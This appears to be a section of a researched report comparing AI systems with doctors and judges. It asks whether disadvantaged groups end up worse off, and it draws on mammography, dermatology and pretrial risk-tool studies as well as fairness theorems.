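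Screening was meant to keep the dengue vaccine available to the people it helped, but most of them went without it too. An AI developer could face the same problem if the checks needed to exclude a small group made the system too expensive for everyone else or put them off using it. The WHO now advises researchers testing new dengue vaccines to take blood from every participant before vaccination, so they can report results separately for people who have never been infected.

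## Medical AI: is the badly served group worse off than with human doctors?

A full comparison of an AI with doctors requires error rates for both, measured separately for the group in question and for other patients. Most studies of bias in medical AI report only the AI's error rates, so they cannot show that a group is worse off with the AI than with doctors.

Suppose an AI replaces doctors. Let *w* be the number of percentage points by which the gap between group B's error rate and group A's widens, and *g* the number of points by which A's error rate falls. Then

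change in B's error rate = *w* − *g*

A wider gap leaves group B worse off only if the gap widens by more than group A's error rate falls. In the original invented example, the gap grows from 0 to 13 points and A's error rate falls by 5 points, so B's rises by 8. If the gap had widened by only 3 points, B's error rate would have fallen by 2.

Researchers seldom collect all four rates, partly because different specialists study fairness and cooperation between AI and doctors. Zhang and colleagues point out that the standard tests in medical imaging measure either fairness or cooperation with doctors, but not both. Evidence about the doctors is also thin. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, searched for studies that compared how well doctors or medical students diagnose conditions on darker and lighter skin. Of the 3,724 articles they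 found, 16 qualified.

### Current evidence that AI does better overall

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports six experiments comparing OpenAI's late-2024 o1 models with doctors. One used 76 real cases from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital. The model and two senior doctors read the same written records from three points in each patient's visit, and each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors scored the lists without being told whether a doctor or the model had written each one, and they could rarely guess. The table gives the share of cases in which a list included the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

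| Point in the visit | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

In another experiment, on five written cases about how to treat a patient, an early version of the model had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using their usual reference sources. But it was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that would be most dangerous to miss.

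Brodeur and colleagues did not break the emergency results down by type of patient. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected that the errors might be concentrated among elderly patients or people who do not speak English, and that nobody could tell. At triage, the model failed on 25 of the 76 patients. It could have failed on every patient in a group making up about a third of the sample and still have beaten both doctors. That is very unlikely, but the published figures do not rule it out. The two doctors were also giving second opinions from records, so their results do not measure the care these patients received.

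The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden is stronger evidence because it randomly assigned 105,915 women and followed them for two years. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI system marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, so that most went to one radiologist and the riskiest went to two. This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

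*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next scheduled one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This 12% reduction could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers set out to show only that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they succeeded. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and the rate of false alarms was about the same.

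MASAI also provides all four numbers for women with extremely dense breasts, whom mammography serves badly because dense tissue can hide a tumour on an X-ray. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports the share of cancers that screening caught in these women.

| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 73.8% | 80.5% |
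| Women with extremely dense breasts | 60.0% | 71.1% |

These women were relatively worse off under both services, but apparently better off with AI than without it. Their disadvantage was 13.8 points without AI and 9.4 points with it. A critic who saw only the right-hand column might have called the AI biased against them.

This good news needs some caution, because the share of cancers caught at screening can rise either when fewer appear later or when screening finds more. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, while the number that appeared later fell only from 93 to 82. If 93 had appeared later in both groups, the share caught with AI would still have been 78.4%, so about two thirds of the improvement came from finding more. Some of the extra cancers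 might have surfaced after the two years, but others might never have harmed anyone. Judging whether women with dense breasts are better off would also require comparing how many of their cancers appeared later, and there were probably too few to compare.

The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so the trial cannot show whether Black women in Sweden gained or lost. There is some reason to ask, because Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that a commercial AI program was more likely to raise false alarms on Black women's mammograms. But they used only mammograms that had turned out to be negative, and did not compare the program's false alarms with those of radiologists reading without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in this way.

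### Earlier studies of bias

The best-known example of bias in medical software is a program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help. It predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program clearly left Black patients worse off relative to white patients. Whether it left them worse off than they would have been without it depends on whom hospitals would have chosen instead. If doctors would also have picked the patients who already used the most care, the program may have changed little.

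Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three American collections of chest X-rays, 707,626 images in all. In the collection with the most detailed patient records, the model was more likely to label sick patients healthy if they were female, Black, Hispanic, under 20 or insured through Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. It made this error more often for Hispanic women than for white women. In one of the other collections the pattern reversed, and the error was most common for men and people over 80, though that collection contained very few healthy people over 80.

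This study cannot establish an absolute loss, because it took its correct answers from labels that a computer program had extracted from radiologists' own reports. By that standard, the radiologists are right by definition. If they overlooked disease in a Black patient, the program labelled the image healthy, and a model that found the disease is marked wrong. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may contain doctors' biases, and warn that a model may amplify them. That is a serious concern, but nobody can measure the amplification without more reliable labels.

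Yang and colleagues, who did compare a model with radiologists, came much closer to an answer. They found that a simple program could guess a patient's race fairly well from the model's internal data, while radiologists looking at the same images did little better than chance. This difference could make the model's errors fall on different groups than a doctor's would. But the gaps they published give *w* without *g*, so we can't tell from them whether any group was worse off with the model.

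A more recent study, *One Size Fits None* by Roller, Hahn and colleagues, has the same limit. It tested models that predict deaths in intensive care, kidney transplant failure and the urgency of emergency cases. The intensive care model scored 0.62 for white patients, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women on a measure of how well it identified the patients who would die. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because this measure tends to be lower where deaths are rarer, and fewer of the Black patients died. On a measure that does not depend on how common deaths are, the model scored 0.89 for white patients and 0.86 for Black patients.

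The urgency model recognized 86% of the most urgent cases overall, but 67% of those among patients whose age was missing from the record. A check by race and sex would not reveal this gap. Roller and colleagues scored the model against the urgency categories that staff had assigned, and a manual check suggested that about 30% of those were wrong. The staff's accuracy was evidently poor, but the study did not measure whether it was worse than the model's for any particular group.

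### Skin disease, where researchers tested both

Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, assembled photographs of skin lesions with diagnoses from biopsies, so the correct answers did not depend on doctors' visual judgment. Several AI programs did worse on dark skin than on light skin, and so did dermatologists. The programs' gap alone is therefore not evidence that patients with dark skin would be worse off with AI, since part of the gap already exists with dermatologists. When the researchers trained the programs further on the new images, the programs' gap closed.

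In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024), doctors in 39 countries diagnosed photographs of skin disease and then saw an AI system's suggestion. Without help, 389 dermatologists listed the right disease among their three guesses for 38% of images, and 459 primary-care doctors did so for 19%. Both groups did about 4 percentage points worse on dark skin. They were also less likely to say they would order a biopsy for images of a particular life-threatening lymphoma when the skin was dark.

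The AI was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, yet it widened the gap in primary-care doctors' accuracy between the two by 5 points. Groh and colleagues suggest that these doctors knew less about which of its suggestions they could rule out on dark skin. Testing the software alone would not have revealed the wider gap. But the suggestions seem to have raised the doctors' accuracy on light skin by about 8 points, so *w* − *g* = 5 − 8 = −3. Patients with dark skin would still have had about 3 fewer wrong diagnoses per 100 than without the AI, though they would have fallen further behind patients with light skin.

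That verdict assumes they would otherwise have seen a primary-care doctor. On the eight main diseases, primary-care doctors using the AI named the right disease as their first choice 22% of the time, and dermatologists without it did so 27% of the time. A clinic that used the AI to avoid sending patients to dermatologists could leave them worse off while truthfully reporting that its own doctors had improved. (These accuracy rates are low because the doctors had only a photograph to go on. In a clinic they could have examined the patient and asked questions.)

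The experiment also suggests that having a doctor check the AI's work, a common proposal, protects patients least when the doctor also finds their disease hard to recognize. When the AI was wrong, doctors replaced a correct first choice with its suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. But when their own guesses were all wrong too, they adopted its wrong answer as their first choice 10% to 14% of the time. In these results, doctors had trouble recognizing the disease more often when the patient had dark skin.

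### Language models and the way patients are described

A language model's medical recommendations can change with details that have no bearing on the illness. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, varying only the description of the patient. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich. For some groups of gay and transgender patients, they recommended mental health assessments six or seven times as often as doctors considered necessary. They also sent patients described as Black or homeless to urgent care more often, so the bias did not always mean too little care.

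The researchers had doctors judge the cases without those descriptions. This is a sensible way to establish what each patient needed, but it does not show what doctors would have done if they had known that a patient was homeless or transgender. Doctors have biases too, which could be smaller or larger than the AI's. The study therefore shows that the AI serves some groups worse than others, but not whether it serves any group worse than doctors would.

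In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) added typing errors, extra spaces, anxious phrasing or slang to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. Four models became about 7% to 9% more likely to tell patients to manage the problem at home, and the changes led to more mistakes for women than for men. People with limited English or little experience of computers are the most likely to write such messages. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, later said that similar changes did not affect human clinicians' judgment.

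If that is right, the gap between patients who write well and patients who write badly is wider with these models than with doctors. Those who write badly are worse off with a model only if the gap widens by more than the model improves on doctors for everyone else. A model that only matched doctors for everyone else would therefore serve them worse. Both studies tested models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones may be more consistent or have different weaknesses.

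### One cut-off for men and women

Even without AI, a medical test can work less well for one group, as bowel cancer screening does for women. Laboratories measure the blood in a stool sample, and people above a set level are offered a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Women's samples contain less blood on average, so at any single cut-off the test finds a smaller share of their cancers. When England introduced the test in 2019, it set the same cut-off for both sexes, 120 micrograms of blood per gram, because of cost and the number of colonoscopies hospitals could provide. Sweden chose 80 for men and 40 for women. That made the shares of cancers found more equal, but more women had a colonoscopy that found nothing.

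The following figures are invented, for 100,000 men of whom 300 have cancer and 100,000 women of whom 200 do.

| Cut-off | Men's cancers found | Women's cancers found | Colonoscopies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 for both | 225 (75%) | 120 (60%) | 6,500 |
| 80 for men, 40 for women | 225 (75%) | 150 (75%) | 8,500 |
| 40 for men, 80 for women | 265 (88%) | 120 (60%) | 8,500 |
| 120 for men, 80 for women | 180 (60%) | 120 (60%) | 5,000 |

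With the same cut-off for both sexes, women fare worse than men but better than they would with no screening. Lowering the women's cut-off to 40 finds 30 more cancers but requires 2,000 more colonoscopies, or about 67 for each additional cancer found. The last row shows levelling down, which equalizes the share of cancers found in men and women by missing 45 more cancers in men.

The third row is harder to dismiss. If hospitals can do only 2,000 more colonoscopies, doing them on men finds 40 cancers instead of 30, because men have more cancer to find. Someone who wanted to save the most people would therefore widen the gap, while someone who thought women had a claim to an equally good test would accept ten more missed cancers to close it. Real figures might make the choice easier, but the policy that finds the most cancers will detect them equally well in men and women only by luck.

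The extra colonoscopies do modest harm in themselves. In one trial that included about 12,000 of them, nobody suffered a perforated bowel or died within 30 days. But they take up staff and equipment, and where a hospital is short of these, patients who already have symptoms may wait longer.

A hospital can adjust an AI system's cut-off for each sex in the same way. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues explain why this method does not extend well to other traits. Each added trait multiplies the number of cut-offs, and the smallest groups have too few patients for a reliable one. People also describe their own race inconsistently. And if the system is worse at telling sick from healthy in one group, no cut-off will give that group both the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate that other groups have.

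### Patients who have no doctor

Some patients have no doctor to diagnose them. This can make a poor system look acceptable, since finding half of all cases is better than finding none. Where no one else would diagnose children, the tuberculosis software that misses so many of their cases would still find some. Roller and colleagues similarly argue that a biased model with clear warnings may help where doctors have no other decision support.

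But people without a doctor nearby are not always people who would go without care. Some would travel to a distant clinic if they felt ill enough. Suppose that, among people with a serious illness, a share *q* would seek care without an app, and that the app correctly tells a share *s* to go, whoever they are. If everyone obeys it,

change in the share who get care = *s* − *q*

If 30% would have gone anyway and the app recognizes 60% of serious cases, the share who get care doubles. If it recognizes only 25% in some group, that group is worse off than it would be without the app, because the app deters more people from going than it prompts to go. A developer who assumes that *q* is zero, meaning that nobody would have gone without the app, will never notice this. The tuberculosis software raises the same danger if a nurse sees a clear X-ray and stops investigating a child who has a cough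 and a sick parent.

A model may also help people less than its test scores suggest. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The models were from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions. But the result is a reason not to assume that a model will do as well as it does on tests when the person using it has no doctor to interpret its answers. The people who gain least may be those who find it hardest to describe their symptoms, and they may also be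 the least likely to have a doctor.

Where *q* really is close to zero, the case for release is strong even if the system serves the group badly by the standards of a rich hospital. The case is weaker if a government treats the software as a reason not to train doctors, because the system should then be compared with the care the group would otherwise have had in a few years.

### A trial that would settle the question

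Researchers could find out whether a particular system leaves a group worse off, but they would need to decide which groups to examine before seeing any results. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI and found that 90% defined groups by demographic traits such as sex and race, 19% by social or economic ones and 14% by medical ones. It then examined three tools under consideration at Stanford's hospitals and, through interviews with patients, doctors and developers, identified 11 groups at risk, most defined by social or medical circumstances. Such interviews cost little, and researchers can use them to decide what to record about each patient.

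The trial could begin with doctors and the AI judging the same patients independently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results, and a panel reviewed any that the AI scored above a set level, even if the radiologists had passed them. In each group of *n* patients, researchers would count the *b* patients whom only the AI got wrong and the *c* patients whom only the doctor got wrong:

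change in the group's error rate = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

If *b* is 90 and *c* is 60 among 1,000 patients, the group's error rate would rise by 3 percentage points. The AI would still have helped 60 people in that group, which matters to anyone designing a rule for deferral. Researchers should count missed cases and false alarms separately.

The correct diagnoses have to come from a source other than the doctors being tested. Biopsies can show whether patients flagged by either the doctor or the AI have the disease. For patients whom both cleared, researchers would have to wait and see who became ill, as in MASAI, or give a more thorough test to a random sample. Without this step, the study would not detect cases in a group that both the doctor and the AI missed.

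Independent judgements do not show what happens when doctors see the AI's advice, as the primary-care doctors in Groh's study did. A second stage should therefore randomly assign patients to their usual service or to the service the hospital proposes to run, even if that is an AI with no doctor. If the usual service in a district is a nurse, or nothing, the comparison group should get that, unless withholding something better would be unethical. Where possible, the trial should measure late diagnoses, complications or deaths, because finding more disease does not always benefit patients.

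The results should include the change in each group's outcomes, with its margin of error. Trials more often test whether a treatment's effect differs between groups, but this doesn't show whether a group is worse off, because it can gain less than others and still gain. A regulator who wanted to protect every group could set the largest loss it would tolerate, much as MASAI's researchers did for all women together, and require the trial to rule out a larger loss in each group. Suppose the limit is an increase of 1 point in missed cases. If a group's data are compatible with anything from 4 points fewer to 3 points more, the trial has not shown that the AI is safe for that group, even if the overall result is clear.

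## Pretrial risk tools: can error rates be made equal, and at whose cost?

A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person, if released, would have returned to court or committed a crime, whereas doctors can usually find out later whether a patient was ill. The missing outcomes complicate every comparison between judges and the software that advises them.

Many US courts use risk tools to predict what defendants will do if a judge releases them. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history, but not race or sex, to score the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. In some courts a formula then turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge is free to ignore. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on such tools and found that most rely on older statistical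 methods. They could identify only one modern machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Pretrial tools' predictions score between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Researchers test these tools on defendants whom judges released, since nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. This is called the *selective labels problem*. Researchers can fill the gap by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, but this underestimates the risk if judges jailed some of them for good reasons that the score leaves out, such as a threat made in court.

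Pretrial errors also harm different people than medical errors do. A missed cancer harms the patient, but when a tool wrongly rates a defendant as safe, the defendant goes home and any harm falls on a victim. A group of defendants can therefore benefit from a tool's mistakes.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about bias in these tools began in 2016 with ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. COMPAS is a commercial tool, then sold by Northpointe, that rates defendants from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly for pretrial decisions. ProPublica followed 7,214 defendants for two years and treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend. It measured reoffending by new arrests.

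| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who were not arrested again were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been flagged. Northpointe replied that flagged defendants of both races were arrested again at about the same rate, as the last row shows. Other critics of ProPublica pointed out that COMPAS was also calibrated by race, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were arrested again at similar rates.

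Northpointe and ProPublica were answering different questions. Northpointe addressed what a judge wants to know about a flagged defendant, which is how likely that person is to reoffend. ProPublica replied from the point of view of defendants, "particularly those wrongly classified as future criminals", and asked how likely the tool is to flag someone who would not reoffend.

ProPublica's data had a flaw, but correcting it does not settle the dispute in either side's favor. According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the way ProPublica built its dataset inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The correction lowers the share of flagged people who were arrested again but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates.

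A bigger limitation is that neither side compared COMPAS with judges, a gap shared by most studies of bias in medical AI. The figures therefore show that Black defendants who stayed out of trouble fared worse than white defendants who did, but not whether they fared worse than they would have if judges had decided without COMPAS. ProPublica also left out COMPAS's separate score for the risk of missing court, which matters a good deal in release decisions.

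### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the figures each side cited are linked by arithmetic. Take a group of *N* people, of whom a share *p* will reoffend. This share is the group's *base rate*. If FNR is the false negative rate, the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* people. The *positive predictive value*, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for each correct flag. Multiplying these gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate, FPR:

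FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders correctly flagged | 325 of 500 | 195 of 300 |
| Other people wrongly flagged | 217 of 500 (43%) | 130 of 700 (19%) |

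The group with the higher base rate has more flags, and therefore more false ones, but fewer people who will not reoffend, so its false positive rate is higher. A developer could instead give both groups a false positive rate of 30% and leave the false negative rates at 35%. Then 68% of flagged people in the higher-base-rate group would reoffend, but only 48% in the other group, so a judge who treated every flag alike would jail people in the other group on weaker evidence.

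Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%, to bring its false positive rate for Black defendants down to the rate for white defendants while keeping its flags equally reliable.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem that does not depend on where anyone sets the cut-off. They considered three conditions:

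- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who will not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even satisfying them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

### What the proofs leave open

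The theorem applies to any way of estimating risk, including a judge's intuition. It is therefore no reason to prefer judges to software, although people often cite it as a defect of algorithms.

It also doesn't justify a gap of any particular size. A better tool would have a much smaller gap: with a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates in the example would be 10% and 4%. Some of the gap in COMPAS scores also remains among people with similar records. Among defendants who were not arrested again, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

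The base rates may be wrong, because the data record arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but police catch 80% of the offenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded rates would be 40% and 25%. A score calibrated to arrests would rate the more heavily policed group as riskier even though both groups reoffended at the same rate, and the conflict between the fairness conditions would come entirely from the arrest records. Nobody knows how much of the gap in Broward County arose this way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust studies of missed court dates more, since courts record those regardless of how many police patrol a neighbourhood.

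A tool that is calibrated by race may not be calibrated by sex. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who treats the rating the same for both sexes will jail women who are less likely to reoffend, on average, than the men in the same category. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. This problem is easier to solve than the racial one because correcting women's scores would not make any man's score less accurate.

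### Who pays for equal error rates

A court can equalize false positive rates by setting a different cut-off for each group. To see who would be worse off, suppose a calibrated score divides people into three levels of risk of reoffending: 20%, 40% and 60%. Group H, with a base rate of 50%, has 100, 300 and 600 people at those levels. Group L, with a base rate of 30%, has 600, 300 and 100. The court begins by jailing everyone at the 60% level. Each jailed person who would have reoffended counts as one crime prevented.

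| Policy | Needlessly jailed, group H | Needlessly jailed, group L | Crimes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, 700 people jailed | 240 (48%) | 40 (6%) | 420 |
| Equal false positive rates, 700 jailed | 138 (28%) | 193 (28%) | 369 |
| Equal false positive rates, nobody extra jailed in L | 28 (6%) | 40 (6%) | 103 |

In the second row, the court raises the cut-off for H and lowers it for L, drawing lots among people with the same score. This spares 102 people in H but needlessly jails 153 more in L, and 51 more crimes occur. If the court jails no one extra in L, as in the third row, no defendant is worse off, but 317 more crimes occur and their victims are harmed.

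Wilms and Heitz (2026) proved in *Fairness vs Performance* that better engineering alone cannot avoid this choice. For a given set of facts about each person, the best achievable trade-offs between a decision-maker's goals and fairness between groups all come from setting a separate cut-off for each group. This holds for any way of building the software and for a wide range of fairness measures, including ones that favour the worst-off group. A developer would need more informative facts about defendants to achieve better trade-offs.

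Some measures of fairness lead to rules that few people would call fair to the individuals involved. For example, if a court wanted the same share of those it jails in each group to be people who would have reoffended, the most efficient way might be to jail lower-risk people in one group while releasing higher-risk ones.

The theorem describes the best possible rules. Existing practice may fall well short of them, in which case both accuracy and equality could improve. In *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments*, Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021) used records of 300,000 people at their first court hearing to adjust a tool so that it scored Black defendants as if they were white. They argue that Black defendants as a class gain and white defendants as a class do not lose. They chose white defendants' treatment as the standard partly to avoid creating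 equality by making one group worse off. But they consider only the effects on defendants. If some of the Black defendants who benefit would go on to commit violent crimes, the change would harm their victims.

A city can also narrow the gap by flagging far fewer people. New York City's old tool recommended release without conditions for 30.8% of Black defendants and 39.5% of white defendants. According to *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, its replacement recommended this for 83.9% of Black defendants and 83.5% of white defendants in its first four months. Similar recommendation rates do not guarantee equal error rates, but the new tool can wrongly flag at most about one in six people of either race.

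### A simulated replacement for New York's judges

The strongest evidence that software could do better than judges comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which used records from New York City. Judges there are supposed to decide on release by predicting whether a defendant will return to court (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). This narrow aim makes the comparison with software fairer, because a judge who is also trying to punish or deter people could look like a poor predictor.

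Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on past cases and then had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done. They used the fact that the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 70%. Since their defendants are alike on average, researchers can start with the people the lenient judge released, whose behaviour they know, and have the model choose which of them to jail until only 70% of that judge's defendants remain free. If fewer people in this group miss court than in the group the strict judge released, the model has chosen better. Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

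Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The judges erred most with the riskiest defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%, apparently because they gave too much weight to the current charge. They were too lenient with high-risk defendants who faced minor charges and too harsh with low-risk defendants who faced serious ones.

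According to the 2017 working paper, such gains were possible while also reducing "the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail". If that is right, New York could have had both less crime and a smaller racial disparity. But that would not mean every subgroup gained. The model would have jailed some people whom judges released, and young people might be overrepresented among them. In Broward County, defendants under 25 were much more likely than middle-aged ones to get a high COMPAS score, and research in Virginia has found that judges there are more lenient towards the young.

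"Crime" in these results mainly means missed court dates, which usually do much less harm than an assault, though the working paper reports reductions in every category, including violent crime. The gains are also simulated, since no court let the model make its decisions, and real judges would have been free to ignore it.

A later study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan used the same New York data, covering 758,027 decisions, but made weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports his estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The estimate is a share of judges, not of errors, so it doesn't support the article's claim that algorithms would be 20% more accurate. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's only where they made such mistakes, a version of selective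 deployment, improved results. Whether replacing all of their decisions would do so depended on how much weight a policymaker gave to jailing people needlessly.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Researchers have run only one randomised trial of a tool in a real court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data from the trial, covering 1,891 first arrests. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the judge received the PSA's scores and a recommendation either to release the person on a signature or to require cash bail. In the rest, the judge had no recommendation.

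The advice made little difference. The judge required cash bail in 25.2% of cases without it and 25.6% with it. Agreement with the PSA rose by about 6 percentage points, but errors did not fall significantly, whether measured by missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes, either overall or by race or sex. The earlier *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) also found little overall effect. It found hints that the advice made the judge more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with men whom the PSA rated as risky, which would have widened an existing difference between the sexes. The advice did not substantially change racial differences.

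The PSA never decided alone in the trial, but the data still provide evidence of what would have happened if it had. In the 943 cases where the judge received no advice, the judge released 195 people on a signature for whom the PSA would have recommended cash bail, and researchers can see how they behaved. The judge required bail from another 89 people whom the PSA would have released on a signature, and nobody can know how they would have behaved without bail. Even if the judge was wrong about all 89, the PSA would have produced more false positives than the judge as long as more than 89 of the 195 stayed out of trouble.

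Using a more exact version of this reasoning, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, with no clear reduction in false negatives. The difference was especially large for non-white arrestees. This is stronger evidence of harm than anything in the COMPAS dispute, because it compares the tool with a judge rather than comparing defendants of different races. If the county had replaced the judge with the PSA, non-white arrestees who posed no danger would have been worse off than they were under the judge. For white arrestees and for women, some of the differences could have been due to chance.

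The team also asked Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, to decide based on the same facts. It too required bail needlessly more often than the judge did. Newer models are much more capable, but given only the same dozen facts, they would still lack whatever the judge learned in the courtroom.

Whether this result counts against the PSA depends on how harmful each error is. For violent crime, the judge did better as long as failing to stop a violent offender was judged at most about 2.9 times as harmful as a needless bail order. If it is ten times as harmful, the trial does not show whether the judge or the PSA did better. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm, and over most of that range the trial does not show which did better.

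The New York and Wisconsin results are compatible. Kleinberg and colleagues tested a flexible model trained on a very large set of cases, while Dane County used a simple points system that recommended bail more often than its judge did. Good software might outperform judges even though the software that courts have bought does not.

### When judges follow only some of the advice

A tool can treat groups equally and still increase inequality if judges follow it selectively. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023) describes two cases. In Kentucky, judges overrode a pretrial tool more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, and racial disparities in bail decisions grew. In Virginia, judges using a sentencing tool were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same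 scores. Something similar happened when primary-care doctors used AI suggestions to diagnose skin disease.

A court that banned overrides would prevent some good decisions as well as bad ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the tool when they overrode it. Those judges were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the tool were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will misbehave.

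Ge and colleagues asked what advice a tool could give that would never widen the gap between groups, whichever parts of it a judge followed. They measured the gap among people who deserve the favourable decision, which here means defendants who would cause no trouble if released. Their theorem says that the advice must meet three requirements:

- Its own gap is no wider than the judge's.
- For every type of defendant in the disadvantaged group, it is at least as favourable as the judge already is.
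- For every type of defendant in the advantaged group, it is no more favourable than the judge already is.

Suppose a judge releases 80% of the harmless white defendants and 60% of the harmless Black defendants. A tool that would release 90% of both groups, and so looks fair, would widen the gap from 20 points to 30 if the judge followed it only for white defendants. A tool that would release 70% of both groups can never widen the gap.

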